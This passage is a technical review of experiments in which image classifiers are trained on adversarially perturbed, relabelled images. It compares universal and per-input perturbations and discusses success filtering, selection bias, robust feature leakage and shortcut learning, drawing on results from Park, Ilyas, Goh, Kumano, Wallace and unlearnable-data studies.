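| ImageNet subset | ℓ∞, 8/255 | 78.7% | 26.5% |
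| CIFAR-10 | ℓ2, 1.0 | 64.3% | 23.3% |

In every row, the gain in accuracy over chance from training on universal perturbations is only a fifth to a quarter of the gain from training on per-input perturbations. The new model still learns something from universal perturbations. On the ImageNet subset with the ℓ∞ budget, it reached 19.1% accuracy even when Park and colleagues used fixed targets, which make shape misleading. But perturbations that people can recognise as birds are much less useful for learning to classify birds than perturbations that look like noise.

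The size of the budget doesn't seem to explain the gap. On images of this size, a perturbation within the ℓ∞ budget can have an ℓ2 norm of about 12, twice the ℓ2 budget, yet the results in the first two rows are similar. On CIFAR-10, Park and colleagues allowed twice the norm that Ilyas and colleagues did and got nearly the same accuracy from per-input perturbations, 64.3% against 63.3%. The networks and the numbers of training images also differed, so this second comparison is only a rough check.

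The accuracies are somewhat optimistic because Park and colleagues tried several learning rates, batch sizes and schedules for each dataset and reported the combination with the highest accuracy on the clean test set. Someone with only the relabelled images couldn't choose settings this way. Ilyas and colleagues point out that validation images from the relabelled set don't predict accuracy on normal images, so they can't be used to decide when to stop training. Ilyas and colleagues therefore reported the accuracy at the end of training instead of the best value along the way. However, choosing the best settings raises the accuracy for both kinds of perturbation, and it is very unlikely to explain a gap of 40 to 50 points.

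### From one image to 256

Park and colleagues varied the size K of the base set from 1 to 256 to see how many images can share a perturbation before the new model learns less. At K = 2, for example, they computed one perturbation for each random pair of images. They used the ImageNet subset with an ℓ2 budget of 6.0.

| Base-set size K | 1 | 2 | 4 | 8 | 16 | 32 | 256 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
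| Accuracy of the new model | 74.5% | 57.1% | 61.3% | 57.4% | 34.3% | 21.8% | 19.1% |

Accuracy falls by 17 points as soon as two images share a perturbation. It then stays roughly level up to K = 8 and drops another 36 points between 8 and 32. Most of the gap therefore appears long before a perturbation has to work on hundreds of images.

The rise from 57.1% to 61.3% between K = 2 and K = 4 is unlikely to mean that four images are better than two, and the safest reading is that K = 2, 4 and 8 are about equally good. Park and colleagues give only one figure for each K, and a different training run or a new set of perturbations might change it by 4 points. Chance differences in which images are in the test set would rarely produce a change that large, because the set has about 3,000 images.

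Training settings may also account for part of the first drop. Park and colleagues used one fixed combination of settings for this experiment instead of choosing the best for each dataset. But the K = 1 figure is identical to the one in the main experiment, where they did choose the best settings, so it may have been taken from there. The K = 256 figure is 4 points below the main result for universal perturbations. If better settings would also add about 4 points at K = 2, the first drop would shrink from 17 points to 13.

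The experiment also changes two things at once. As K grows, each perturbation has to work on more images, and the dataset contains fewer distinct perturbations. At K = 2 there is one perturbation for every two images, and at K = 32 there is one for every 32. Park and colleagues' tests of variety suggest that the number of distinct perturbations matters little, but they ran those tests on fully universal perturbations, which all look similar, so halving the number at K = 2 could matter more.

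As K increases, accuracy falls well before the patterns become recognisable. Park and colleagues could clearly identify the target class only from about K = 64 upwards, by which point the new model's accuracy had already fallen almost as far as it would. The appearance of recognisable shapes therefore does not explain why the perturbations become less useful for training.

### Base sets of similar images

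A universal perturbation may contain so little because its base set is too mixed. A pattern that has to make a model classify dogs, trucks and mushrooms as birds can use only what works on all of them, but a pattern for dogs alone could be more specific. Park and colleagues tested this by drawing each base set from a single class, such as "dog", or from a single original ImageNet class within it, such as one breed of terrier. They then built the relabelled datasets as before.

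| Images in each base set | Accuracy of the new model |
|---|---|
| Random classes | 23.2% |
| One class | 23.9% |
| One subclass | 27.1% |

Restricting the base set to one class makes a difference of only 0.7 points, well within the error expected from a test set of this size. Restricting it to one subclass adds 3.9 points, which may be a real improvement but closes only 8% of the gap to per-input perturbations. The mixture of classes is therefore not the main problem, since even among terriers, a new model learns little about the target from a perturbation that has to work on many photographs.

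This agrees with the drop at K = 2. Two photographs of terriers differ in pose, lighting and background, and a per-input perturbation can use all of these details. Park and colleagues also computed perturbations over many copies of a single photograph, cropped and recoloured in ways that are standard in training. These perturbations looked similar to ordinary universal ones, though their patterns were less clear. So a perturbation can begin to look universal even when it is computed from one photograph, provided that it has to work on many versions of that photograph.

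### Sharing the norm budget

A simpler explanation for the drop at K = 2 is that the two images share the budget. If each image uses half of the perturbation's norm, the attack should be equivalent to two separate attacks, each with half the budget. Park and colleagues tested this by building a dataset from per-input perturbations with an ℓ2 budget of 3.0 and comparing it with the dataset built from pairs of images with a budget of 6.0.

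| Base-set size K | ℓ2 budget | Accuracy of the new model |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6.0 | 74.5% |
| 1 | 3.0 | 76.6% |
| 2 | 6.0 | 57.1% |

Halving the norm of a per-input perturbation did no harm, while sharing the full norm between two images caused a 17-point drop. Sharing the norm therefore can't explain the drop at K = 2. Halving is a stricter test than necessary, because if the two images have perpendicular gradients, each can get a component of 6.0/√2, or about 4.2, in its own best direction. Per-input perturbations do well at both 3.0 and 6.0, so they would very probably do well at 4.2.

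For larger base sets, sharing the norm could still contribute to the second drop, between K = 8 and K = 32. With 16 images, each would have a budget of 0.375 if the norm were split equally, or 1.5 if the gradients were perpendicular. Park and colleagues didn't test per-input perturbations this small, and at some point a smaller budget must reduce what a new model can learn.

Park and colleagues infer that optimising over several images produces a fundamentally different kind of perturbation, perhaps because the perturbation has to interact with the different non-robust features in each image. The result at K = 2 is consistent with this, but it also has a simpler explanation. Each image in a pair receives a pattern that the attack partly fitted to the other image, and this part may just interfere with the new model's training.

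To distinguish between the two explanations, one could independently compute a perturbation of norm 4.2 for each image in a pair, add the two perturbations, and apply the sum to both images. If a model trained on these images still reached about 75%, joint optimisation would be responsible for the drop. If it reached only about 57%, the leftover pattern from the other image would be enough to explain the drop.

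## What to do with inputs on which the attack fails

Park and colleagues dropped the images on which their universal perturbations failed. A dataset builder could instead keep those images, with either the target label or the original one. The builder could also try to make the attack succeed on them by using a larger perturbation, a different target or a different perturbation of the same size.

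| Treatment of failures | What the label means | Set size | Norm | Mix of images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keep, target label | The class the attack aimed at | Unchanged | Unchanged | Unchanged |
| Keep, original label | Target class for successes, correct class for failures | Unchanged | Unchanged | Unchanged overall, but different under each label |
| Drop | The source model's prediction | Smaller | Unchanged | Fewer hard images |
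| Enlarge the perturbation | The source model's prediction, unless the picture itself changes | Slightly smaller | Larger on hard images | Nearly unchanged |
| Retry with another target | The source model's prediction | Slightly smaller | Unchanged | Easy targets over-represented |
| Retry with another perturbation | The source model's prediction | Somewhat smaller | Unchanged | Fewer hard images |

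### Keeping the failures

If the builder draws targets at random and keeps every image under its target label, the photograph doesn't influence the label. Horses, green backgrounds and blurry pictures each appear as often under "frog" as under "truck", apart from chance differences. But the dataset then keeps the mismatched labels that Park and colleagues filtered out.

Keeping the images on which the attack fails may do less harm than it seems if the perturbation is universal. The pattern for "bird" is the same in every image, including those on which it fails, so a new model can still learn to associate it with the label. Failed per-input attacks are more worrying, because the search may never have found a pattern characteristic of birds. That is probably what happened when Ilyas and colleagues attacked a robustly trained source model and kept every image.

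There is some theoretical support for keeping failures in *Theoretical Understanding of Learning from Adversarial Perturbations* (Kumano, Kera and Yamasaki, 2024). It studies a network with one hidden layer, two classes (+1 and −1) and training images that are nearly perpendicular to one another. The source model's decision boundary is then linear, so every perturbation points along the same line, towards one class or the other. In effect there are only two universal perturbations. A new model trained on the perturbed images and their target labels classifies a test image z by the sign of

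$$\frac{\sum_n \lambda_n t_n \langle x_n, z\rangle}{\sum_n \lambda_n} \;+\; \varepsilon\,\frac{f(z)}{\left\|\sum_n \mu_n y_n x_n\right\|}$$

Here f(z) is the source model's linear score, xₙ is a training image with original label yₙ and target tₙ, and the λ's and μ's are positive weights. The first term comes from the training images and their target labels. The second comes from the perturbations and pushes the new model towards the source model's answer. The theorem doesn't require any individual attack to have succeeded.

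With random targets, the photographs' contributions largely cancel out. For a test image that slightly resembles all N training images, the photographs' term shrinks at least as fast as 1/N and the perturbations' term only as 1/√N, so the perturbations dominate in a large enough dataset. But the theorem requires a norm budget that shrinks as N grows and is far below the budgets researchers use. We can't use it to determine how many failures a real dataset can tolerate.

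Restoring the original labels of the failures causes a different problem. Suppose universal attacks succeed on 60% of 10,000 images. The other 4,000 are correctly labelled photographs, from which a new model can learn what birds and trucks look like, so its accuracy on ordinary test images no longer measures what the perturbations contain. The original label may also differ from the source model's prediction, because an attack aimed at "bird" can make the model classify a dog as a "cat".

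If the attack fails on a photograph of a dog and the source model predicts "cat", the builder could label the photograph "cat", so that every label is the source model's prediction. But the label then depends partly on the photograph, because something about this particular dog made the model predict "cat".

### Enlarging the perturbation

Researchers who want every attack to succeed often let the norm vary. In *Adversarial Images through Stega Glasses* (2020), two of the attacks, including a version of PGD, gradually increase the distortion until the classifier errs, using at most 200 iterations per image. The study therefore reports the average norm alongside the success rate.

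A universal perturbation may need to be much larger to fool an image on which it failed. To first order, it succeeds when its norm reaches r/a, where r is the norm of the smallest perturbation that fools the image and a is the alignment. For an image with r = 0.6, the required norm is 7.5 if the alignment is 0.08, a little above Park and colleagues' ℓ2 budget of 6.0, and 30 if the alignment is 0.02. If the alignment is negative, enlarging the perturbation moves the image further from the boundary, unless the boundary curves.

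Park and colleagues multiplied a universal perturbation aimed at "bird" by different constants. Larger constants raised its success rate on ordinary networks, but it had no effect on a robustly trained network at any scale. Enlarging a perturbation can therefore make many failed attacks succeed on an ordinary source model, but few or none on a robust one.

A targeted per-input attack can also fail because it moves the input in a poor direction. *Delving into Transferable Adversarial Examples and Black-box Attacks* (2016) found that even the source model didn't assign the target label to most images produced by targeted fast gradient-based attacks, however large the distortion. Moving along a single gradient direction reaches only a few labels, and the target usually isn't among them. Taking more gradient steps would help with these inputs, but allowing a larger perturbation would not.

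Even when enlarging the perturbation makes the attack succeed, the perturbation's norm will depend on the image. If dog images need a larger perturbation than airplane images to be classified as "bird", the strongest bird patterns will be on dog images. The perturbation is also no longer guaranteed to stay within the budget, so a model trained on the dataset may learn from changes to robust features as well as non-robust ones.

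A large enough perturbation may make the picture show the target class, in which case the target label is correct. *Evaluating Robustness to Context-Sensitive Feature Perturbations of Different Granularities* (2020) therefore asks people whether the perturbed image still shows its original class. If it doesn't, the study counts the search as having failed to find a suitable perturbation. This keeps the meaning of the labels clear, but it requires people to judge every image and brings back some of the failures that enlarging the perturbation was meant to avoid.

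### Trying another target or another perturbation

An attack that cannot make a classifier label an image "bird" can sometimes make it label the same image "dog". *One pixel attack for fooling deep neural networks* (2017) counts, for each image, how many of the nine wrong CIFAR-10 classes the attack can reach. If the count is zero, the attack fails whatever the target class, and if it is one, the image can be given only one wrong label.

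Retrying failed attacks with new random targets makes the final labels less random. Suppose that attacks on cats succeed 90% of the time for "dog" and 30% of the time for each of the other eight wrong classes. The builder draws a target at random, and draws again after every failure. If the attempts are independent, 0.9/(0.9 + 8 × 0.3), or 27%, of the cats end up labelled "dog", although "dog" made up 11% of the draws. The new model can then learn that cat shapes go with the label "dog".

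Keeping the target and changing the perturbation avoids this, but it works only if different perturbations fail on different images. If each perturbation succeeds on 60% of images and the failures are independent, a second perturbation raises the total to 84% and a third to 94%. If every perturbation fails on the same images, the total stays at 60%. Park and colleagues' perturbations for the same target looked much alike, so the gain may be small.

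As a last resort, the builder could compute a per-input perturbation for each remaining image, which would almost always succeed within the same budget. But then the dataset would no longer measure only what universal perturbations contain. Park and colleagues' new models learned far more from per-input perturbations than from universal ones, so even a minority of per-input perturbations could account for most of the accuracy of a model trained on the dataset.

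### The cost of balancing

Dropping failures leaves some groups of images larger than others, and making them equal again can mean discarding many more images. Take three groups of 1,000 images with success rates of 0.9, 0.6 and 0.3. The attack succeeds on 900, 600 and 300 of them, so dropping the failures removes 40% of the images and leaves 1,800. To make the groups equal, the builder has to cut the two larger ones to 300 each, which leaves 900 images, half of those that remained.

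With equal starting groups, the share of successes that survives balancing is the lowest success rate divided by the average one, here 0.3/0.6.

In a real dataset, the groups are combinations of original and target class. CIFAR-10's 50,000 training images form 100 combinations of about 500 images each, and a single combination on which the attack rarely succeeds limits all the others. Success rates can vary enormously between combinations, at least for weak attacks. *Adversarial Training Can Provably Improve Robustness* (2024) describes a targeted attack on CIFAR-10 that works only through robust features, extracted with an adversarially trained network. Under this attack, an ordinary classifier labelled dogs as cats 15.16% of the time and cats as dogs 9.60% of the time, but cars as planes only 0.34% of the time.

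At a success rate of 0.34%, fewer than two of 500 car images would remain, and a balanced dataset would have at most about 200 images. Ordinary attacks succeed far more often than this one, so far fewer images should be lost in practice. But the pairs would plausibly rank the same way under other attacks, because a perturbation has less to change when two classes look alike, as cats and dogs do.

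The builder could balance the groups less wastefully by attacking more images from the harder ones. Getting 900 successes from each of the three groups would take 1,000, 1,500 and 3,000 images, which is possible only if the hardest group has images to spare. Alternatively, the builder could keep all 1,800 successes and weight each image during training by the inverse of its group's success rate. By the usual formula for effective sample size, (Σw)²/Σw², these weighted images are equivalent to about 1,470 equally weighted ones, compared with 900 after discarding.

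Park and colleagues don't say which images they removed to shrink their per-input dataset for comparison with the universal one. If they chose at random, the universal dataset contains the images that were easier to perturb and the per-input dataset contains a cross-section. Using the same images with the same targets in both would remove this difference.

### Selection within a class

Balancing equalises the number of horses under each label, but the horses labelled "frog" can still differ from the horses labelled "truck". The following numbers are invented to illustrate this.

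Of 1,000 photographs of horses, 20% have green backgrounds. A universal perturbation aimed at "frog" succeeds on 90% of those and 40% of the rest, perhaps because the source model already gives green pictures a higher "frog" score. The builder keeps only the images on which the attack succeeds, 180 with green backgrounds and 320 without, so the share with green backgrounds rises from 20% to 36%.

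For another 1,000 horses with the same backgrounds, the target is "truck", and the attack succeeds on half of them whatever the background.

| Retained horses | Label "frog" | Label "truck" |
|---|---|---|
| Green background | 180 | 100 |
| Other background | 320 | 400 |
| Total | 500 | 500 |

The original class is balanced, with 500 horses under each label. But a horse on a green background is now more likely to be labelled "frog" than "truck", so the label contains information about the unperturbed photograph.

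That information can help classify real test images. The rule "green means frog, anything else means truck" is right on 58% of these 1,000 training images. If 60% of real frogs and 10% of real trucks appear against green backgrounds, the same rule is right on 75% of a test set with equal numbers of each. A weak association in the training set can therefore produce a much larger gain in test accuracy, and none of that gain comes from the perturbation.

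The builder could also balance the backgrounds, but only after identifying them, and the source model may respond to many other properties that nobody has identified. As another example of information left in the photograph, Kumano and colleagues note that a frog picture labelled "horse" may have horses in the background. An attack aimed at "horse" would presumably succeed more often on such a picture.

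Discarding the failures also tends to favour whatever the source model already associates with the target. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a model separates cats from dogs with a score spread evenly between 0 and 4 for cats and between 0 and −4 for dogs, and that a perturbation shifts the score by 2 towards its target. An attack aimed at "dog" then succeeds only on cats with original scores below 2, which average 1. An attack aimed at "cat" leaves every cat classified as a cat, so all of them are kept, and their original scores average 2. The results for dogs mirror these.

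| Original class | Target label | Average score before the attack |
|---|---|---|
| Cat | Cat | 2 |
| Dog | Cat | −1 |
| Cat | Dog | 1 |
| Dog | Dog | −2 |

After balancing, the four groups are the same size. The images labelled "cat" have an average original score of 0.5, and those labelled "dog" average −0.5. Without filtering, both averages would be zero. The first term in Kumano and colleagues' formula therefore no longer cancels out, and it pushes the new model towards the source model's answers, as the perturbations do.

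One way to prevent this is to decide which images to keep before drawing their targets. The builder would add the perturbation for each of the ten classes to an image, keep the image only if all ten attacks succeed, and then draw its target at random. The dataset would still contain fewer hard images, but the shortage would be the same under every label.

Keeping only the images on which every attack succeeds makes the dataset smaller. Suppose the attack aimed at an image's own class always succeeds, and the attacks aimed at the other nine classes each succeed on 60% of images. Only 1% of images remain if those nine attacks fail independently, but 60% remain if they all fail on the same images.

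### Learning from wrong labels alone

Wallace's experiment shows that information of this kind can be enough to train a fairly accurate model. He first trained a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 for only two passes through the data, after which it classified 63.1% of test images correctly. He then ran it on all 50,000 training images and kept only the 18,768 it misclassified, labelling each with the model's wrong prediction. A new ResNet-18 trained only on these unperturbed, mislabelled images reached 49.7% accuracy on the original test set.

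In a second experiment, Wallace trained a network to recognise handwritten digits, ran it on pictures of clothing and recorded which digit it predicted for each, so that a dress might be labelled "8". A new network trained only on the clothing pictures and these labels recognised 91.04% of real digits. The figure rose to 94.5% when he rescaled the clothing images with the mean and variance of the digit images.

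Wallace concludes that the original relabelling experiment is a special case of learning from a model's errors. In his view, the wrong labels carry information about the source model, so training on them is an indirect form of distillation (training one model to imitate another). If so, this kind of learning doesn't require the perturbations.

We can't infer the size of the selection effect from the 49.7%, because Wallace's labels contain much more information about the photographs than labels would after success filtering. The source model assigned every one of Wallace's labels based on the unperturbed image. In a filtered dataset, targets are drawn at random, and the image affects only whether the example is kept.

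The errors also show which classes resemble one another. A weak classifier probably mistakes animals mostly for other animals, and vehicles for other vehicles. A new model that learned only to separate these two groups, and guessed within each, would get 20% of CIFAR-10's test images right, twice the chance rate. Learning finer similarities could raise its accuracy further. Balancing the original and target labels would remove the information about class resemblance, but not the differences between individual horses. Wallace didn't run a balanced version, so it isn't clear how much of the 49.7% would remain.

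Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues, who ran the original experiment, reply in *Discussion and Author Responses* (2019) that this is learning features from labels. A moderately accurate model might associate green backgrounds with frogs and therefore label a horse on grass "frog". A new model trained on such labels learns the same association, which helps it recognise real frogs. They compare this to ordinary training, in which a network learns features from labels that people supply.

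They also point out that their results hold when the new model has a different architecture from the source model, so the new model can't be copying the source model's weights. It could instead be learning the same features, which is what they originally proposed. They cite Preetum Nakkiran's perturbations, which fool a source model but don't help a new model to generalise, as evidence that consistency with the source model's predictions isn't sufficient.

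The reply defends the original experiment well. Ilyas and colleagues drew targets at random and kept every image, so a green background could not make the label "frog" more likely. Engstrom and colleagues rely on this when they write that random labels leave a feature uncorrelated with the assigned label before the attack. Success filtering breaks that condition. In the horse example, let a feature be +1 for a green background and −1 for any other, and let the label be +1 for "frog" and −1 for "truck". Their average product is zero before filtering and 0.16 after it.

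The reply therefore strengthens the concern when the dataset is filtered. Everyone agrees that a new model can learn about frogs from green backgrounds, and a green background is part of the photograph, not the perturbation.

In Park and colleagues' comparison, selection would mainly affect the universal dataset, because the per-input attacks succeeded on every image. Any accuracy gained from selection would make universal perturbations look more informative than they are. Some of the 13 points by which the universal dataset beat chance may therefore come from the choice of photographs, and the true gap between the two kinds of perturbation may be wider than the measured one.

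### Removing the perturbation

A simple control would measure how much a new model can learn from selection alone:

1. Build the dataset as usual, including filtering and balancing.
2. Replace each perturbed image with its unperturbed original, and keep the target label.
3. Train new models on both versions with the same settings and several random seeds.
4. Test them all on ordinary photographs with correct labels.

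If a model trained on the unperturbed version gets 10% accuracy on a ten-class task, which is chance, the choice of images added nothing to its accuracy. If it gets 20% and a model trained on the perturbed version gets 23%, most of the latter's accuracy above chance could have come from the choice of images. Nobody seems to have published this control for a set of photographs filtered by attack success.

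This control could overstate how much selection contributes to the original result. When a universal perturbation is present, the new model can fit nearly every label by detecting it and may never learn about green backgrounds, but without the perturbation, the model has only the photographs to learn from.

A second version would keep the competition but add random noise to the retained images instead of the universal perturbation. Each target class would have its own noise pattern, with the same norm as the perturbation. The noise would predict the label just as reliably but contain no information about real birds or trucks.

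*Adversarial Examples that Fool both Computer Vision and Time-Limited Humans* (2018) set a precedent by comparing people's responses to perturbed images with their responses to unperturbed images and to images with the same perturbation flipped vertically. The flipped perturbation has almost the same statistics as the original, so it tests whether people err merely because the image is degraded. For universal perturbations, random noise would be a safer control than flipping, because an upside-down bird's head in the perturbation might still teach a model something about birds.

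Kumano and colleagues removed the perturbations in an experiment on artificial data. They trained a source model on 1,000 inputs of pure noise, randomly labelled +1 or −1. They then perturbed a separate set of noise images towards random targets, and trained new models on this set with and without the perturbations. With 10,000 images of 10,000 values each, a new model trained on the perturbed set correctly classified 99% of the source model's training data, compared with 50%, which is chance, for one trained on the unperturbed set.

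This is the right comparison, but it involved no selection to measure, since the targets were random and Kumano and colleagues don't mention discarding failures. The 50% result confirms that a new model learns nothing from unfiltered, randomly labelled images alone.

The reverse control removes the images and keeps the perturbations. *Wide Two-Layer Networks can Learn from Adversarial Perturbations* (Kumano, Kera and Yamasaki, 2024) proves that, under certain conditions, a network trained on perturbations alone gives the same answers as one trained on correctly labelled data. Both networks must have two layers and be wide enough, and the test input must be far enough from the relevant decision boundaries. In experiments with simulated data, the agreement improved as the number of input values rose.

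This reverse control is less reliable for real photographs. When Kumano and colleagues added perturbations to noise instead of CIFAR-10 images, the new models scored between 9.7% and 10.2%, no better than chance. The same kinds of perturbation on real photographs, with random targets, had given 54.9% to 77.2%. The perturbations still had their content, but noise differs so much from photographs that the new models apparently couldn't apply what they had learned. A low score without the images therefore doesn't show that the extra accuracy came from the images.

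One of Park and colleagues' own checks comes close to measuring selection. They froze the internal features of networks already trained on ordinary data and trained only a linear classifier on top, using the universal dataset with the ℓ∞ budget. The classifier reached 36.9% accuracy on the original test set with features from an ordinary network, and 22.3% with features from a robustly trained one.

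A perturbation within the budget should barely change the robust network's features, so it is surprising that a linear classifier trained on those features scores twice the chance rate. Park and colleagues' explanation is that the perturbations can still shift robust features slightly towards the target. Keeping only the photographs on which the attack succeeded would produce the same result if those photographs already resembled their targets a little. Training the same classifier on the unperturbed versions of those photographs would show which explanation is right.

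## What a model learns from the relabelled images

If a model trained on relabelled images recognises real birds and trucks, this suggests that the perturbations contain useful non-robust features, but the model's accuracy is an imperfect measure of them. Some of the accuracy may come from robust features, which a small perturbation can shift slightly but not reverse. Accuracy may also be low even when the perturbations contain useful features, because the model may have learned an easier way to fit the training labels that doesn't work on ordinary photographs.

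### Robust feature leakage

In their reply to *Robust Feature Leakage*, Ilyas and colleagues give the example of a robust feature that equals 1 for every cat and −1 for every dog, and an attack that can move it by 0.1 towards the target class.

| Photograph | Target label | Feature after the attack |
|---|---|---|
| Cat | Cat | 1.1 |
| Cat | Dog | 0.9 |
| Dog | Cat | −0.9 |
| Dog | Dog | −1.1 |

With random targets, all four rows are equally common. The feature averages 0.1 over images labelled "cat" and −0.1 over images labelled "dog", so a linear classifier trained on this feature alone learns that positive values mean "cat". It classifies only half of the training images correctly, but gets every unperturbed test photograph right. A very weak correlation in the training set can therefore produce high test accuracy.

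With fixed targets, only the two middle rows occur. The classifier learns that positive values mean "dog" and gets every test photograph wrong.

Gabriel Goh measured this leakage on CIFAR-10 in three steps:

1. Train a linear classifier to resist small perturbations, and use its ten class scores as features. Because the scores are linear, Goh could calculate exactly how far a perturbation can move them, and confirmed that they are robust up to an ℓ2 norm of 0.25.
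2. Train a second linear classifier on the relabelled images, using only those ten scores.
3. Test the second classifier on ordinary photographs with correct labels.

With random targets, the second classifier reached 23.5%, 13.5 points above chance. Goh compares this with 88%, but that figure matches the result for restricted ImageNet. On CIFAR-10, the model in the original experiment reached 63.3%, 53.3 points above chance, so the leakage Goh found could account for about a quarter of that gain.

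Goh calls this a weak lower bound, since features from a robust deep network might reveal more. However, the test measures what a model could learn from robust features, and the network in the original experiment may have relied on them less if the non-robust features were easier to use. Goh also checked robustness only up to half of the attack's budget of 0.5, so some of these features might be non-robust at the full budget.

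With fixed targets, the second classifier reached 6.81% accuracy, which is below chance, so leakage can't explain the 43.7% in the original experiment. Goh accepts that non-robust features plausibly account for most of that figure.

### Leakage from universal perturbations

Leakage is a greater concern for universal perturbations because the accuracy is so low. Park and colleagues got 26.5% with the ℓ∞ budget and random targets. They point out that a ResNet-18 with random features exceeds 30% if only its last layer is trained.

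With fixed targets, accuracy fell to at most 19.1%, so more than half of the gain over chance remained. Leakage may not account for all of the 7.4-point drop, since misleading shapes also compete with the perturbation during training. This control also doesn't fully rule out selection through filtering, because the birds on which an attack aimed at "cat" succeeds may be the most cat-like ones.

Park and colleagues adapted Goh's test to deep networks by freezing each network's features and training only a new last layer on the universal dataset. They tested the source model, the robustly trained model and two other networks.

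| Network that supplies the features | Accuracy on ordinary photographs |
|---|---|
| Source model | 36.9% |
| Same design, different random start | 35.0% |
| VGG16, a different design | 26.4% |
| Robustly trained network | 22.3% |

The second row shows that the perturbations exploit more than quirks of the source model. The comparison with VGG16 is less convincing, because VGG16 leads the robust network by only 4 points. Park and colleagues conclude that some leakage occurs but can't account for the whole signal, and the fixed-target result supports this conclusion.

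Park and colleagues' scaling experiment makes leakage through the perturbations a less likely source of the robust network's 22.3%, and the choice of photographs a more likely one. If the perturbations moved robust features towards the target, enlarging one enough should have changed a robust network's prediction, but it never did. The robust network did react to a different universal perturbation, which Park and colleagues had computed against it with an ℓ2 norm of 30. The evidence is indirect because the scaling test used ℓ2 perturbations aimed at "bird", while the 22.3% comes from ℓ∞ perturbations aimed at all ten classes.

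### A shared pattern as a shortcut

In a universal dataset, the images labelled "bird" all contain similar patterns. Part of each pattern may resemble a real bird's head, but other details may appear in no real photograph, and these details predict the training label just as well. A model that relies on them can fit the training set perfectly and still fail on photographs of real birds. A rule that works in training but not on the images we care about is called a shortcut.

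Research on "unlearnable" data shows how strongly networks can prefer shortcuts. A photo owner adds small perturbations to the photos but leaves the labels correct, hoping that any model trained on them will do badly on ordinary photos. In *Unlearnable Examples*, Huang, Ma and colleagues (2021) compared a separate perturbation for each image with one perturbation shared by all images in a class, using CIFAR-10 and an ℓ∞ budget of 8/255.

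Their clearest comparison uses random noise. With different noise on every image, the network learned normally. With one noise pattern per class, it learned something from the photographs at first, but its accuracy on clean images collapsed after about 15 passes through the data. Sandoval-Segura, Singla and colleagues repeated the version with one pattern per class in *What Can We Learn from Unlearnable Datasets?* (2023). Their ResNet-18 reached 10.03% accuracy, which is chance, compared with 94.37% when trained on the unperturbed images. Random noise contains no information about cats or trucks, so the network must have learned to recognise the noise itself.

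Huang and colleagues also used the algorithm of Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues to compute one universal adversarial perturbation per class. The accuracy of a network trained with these perturbations peaked at no more than 50% and then fell. The network still learned when each image had its own adversarial perturbation from a 20-step attack. This difference depends partly on the strength of the attack. Liu, Chen and Zhang (2026) note in *Perturbation-Induced Linearization* that per-image perturbations do spoil training when the attack takes 250 steps.

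These experiments differ from the relabelling experiment in how much information the photographs carry about the label. When labels are correct, a network can learn them from the photographs, so it has to ignore that information to rely on the shortcut. Random target labels are almost unrelated to the photographs, so the network has even less to learn from besides the pattern. The low accuracy of Park and colleagues' universal models may therefore reflect which part of the pattern the models learned, and not only how much useful information the pattern contained.

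### Does variety remove the shortcut?

Park and colleagues found that using more universal perturbations raised accuracy only marginally, which is their main evidence against this explanation. If the model had been memorising a few patterns, adding more patterns should have made memorising harder and raised accuracy by more.

Huang and colleagues ran a small version of the same test on their own perturbations, which they had optimised to make the training labels easy to predict. They generated two patterns per class and gave each image one of them at random. Under standard training, accuracy on clean images rose from 16.42% to 25.41%. With stronger data augmentation (random changes to the training images), it rose from 22.89% to 56.20%. The shortcut therefore still worked with two patterns, but became much weaker when the images also varied in other ways. Park and colleagues used only standard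 augmentation, so variety might have helped them more with stronger augmentation.

The number of distinct perturbations is also a poor measure of variety. *Availability Attacks Create Shortcuts* (Yu, Zhang and colleagues, 2021) examined perturbations from several methods for making data unlearnable, most of which give each image its own perturbation. The researchers trained a linear classifier to predict each photograph's label from the perturbation alone. It fitted 100% of the training labels for four of the five sets and 91.5% for the fifth, untargeted adversarial perturbations. The same kind of classifier fitted only 49.9% when trained on the clean photographs.

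Thousands of different perturbations can therefore work like just ten patterns, one per class, if those for each class lie close together. Yu and colleagues generated such clusters by drawing random points around the corners of a high-dimensional cube and turning them into images. These perturbations damaged training about as much as optimised ones. Since Park and colleagues' universal perturbations for each target looked alike, adding more of them probably left the shortcut in place. A better check would be to train a linear classifier to predict the target from the perturbation alone and see whether its accuracy falls as the perturbations become more varied.

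But a shortcut of this kind doesn't always lead to low accuracy. Targeted per-input adversarial perturbations were among the sets that a linear classifier fitted perfectly, yet models in the relabelling experiment learn a great deal from per-input perturbations. Accuracy depends on whether the part of the perturbation that is easiest to learn also appears in real photographs, and for per-input perturbations much of it evidently does.

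A pattern can be easy for a neural network to learn even when a linear classifier can't separate it. Sandoval-Segura and colleagues tested autoregressive perturbations, in which a fixed rule sets each pixel's value from those of its neighbours. A linear classifier fitted only 39.58% of the labels from these perturbations, fewer than from clean photographs, yet a ResNet-18 trained on the perturbed images reached only 13.77% test accuracy. A small convolutional network can tell the patterns apart, so they are simple for the kind of model that researchers train on images.

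The most recent work mostly supports the idea that networks learn simple rules. Liu and colleagues made perturbations using only a linear classifier, which took less than a minute of computing on CIFAR-10. Training on the perturbed images cut a ResNet-18's accuracy on clean photographs from 92.11% to 12.77%. Networks trained on these images also behaved more like linear models, as did those trained on unlearnable data made by other methods.

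### Useful features behind a low accuracy

A network with useful internal features can still score badly on clean photographs if its last layer combines those features wrongly. Sandoval-Segura and colleagues tested this by freezing a network's features and retraining the last layer on 5,000 clean, correctly labelled CIFAR-10 images. For comparison, they did the same with a network whose features were random.

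| Perturbations in the first training set | Accuracy before retraining | Best accuracy after retraining the last layer |
|---|---|---|
| None, random features | – | 35.97% |
| Adversarial, one per image | 7.96% | 69.99% |
| Random noise, one pattern per class | 10.03% | 66.79% |
| Error-minimising, one per image | 24.56% | 39.56% |
| Error-minimising, one pattern per class | 14.49% | 34.09% |

Huang and colleagues introduced error-minimising perturbations, which the attacker optimises to lower the training loss. The network trained on per-image adversarial perturbations had the lowest accuracy before retraining and the highest afterwards. Ranking training sets by accuracy on clean photographs before retraining can therefore give almost the reverse order of how much useful information a network learned from them.

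The last column gives the best result from any point in training, so it is somewhat generous. With random noise, the network learned useful features in the first few passes through the data, but these later deteriorated, whereas with adversarial perturbations the features kept improving. The last row shows that a shared pattern can also prevent a network from learning anything more useful than random features.

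Park and colleagues' experiment with frozen features supports the same conclusion. A new last layer trained on the universal dataset reached 36.9%, but a network trained from scratch on the same data reached only 26.5%. The images evidently held more signal than the new network used. The frozen features had an advantage, since they came from training on correctly labelled photographs, and the last layer only had to learn which features went with which label. Park and colleagues didn't try the reverse test, which would keep the features learned from universal perturbations and retrain the last layer on clean images.

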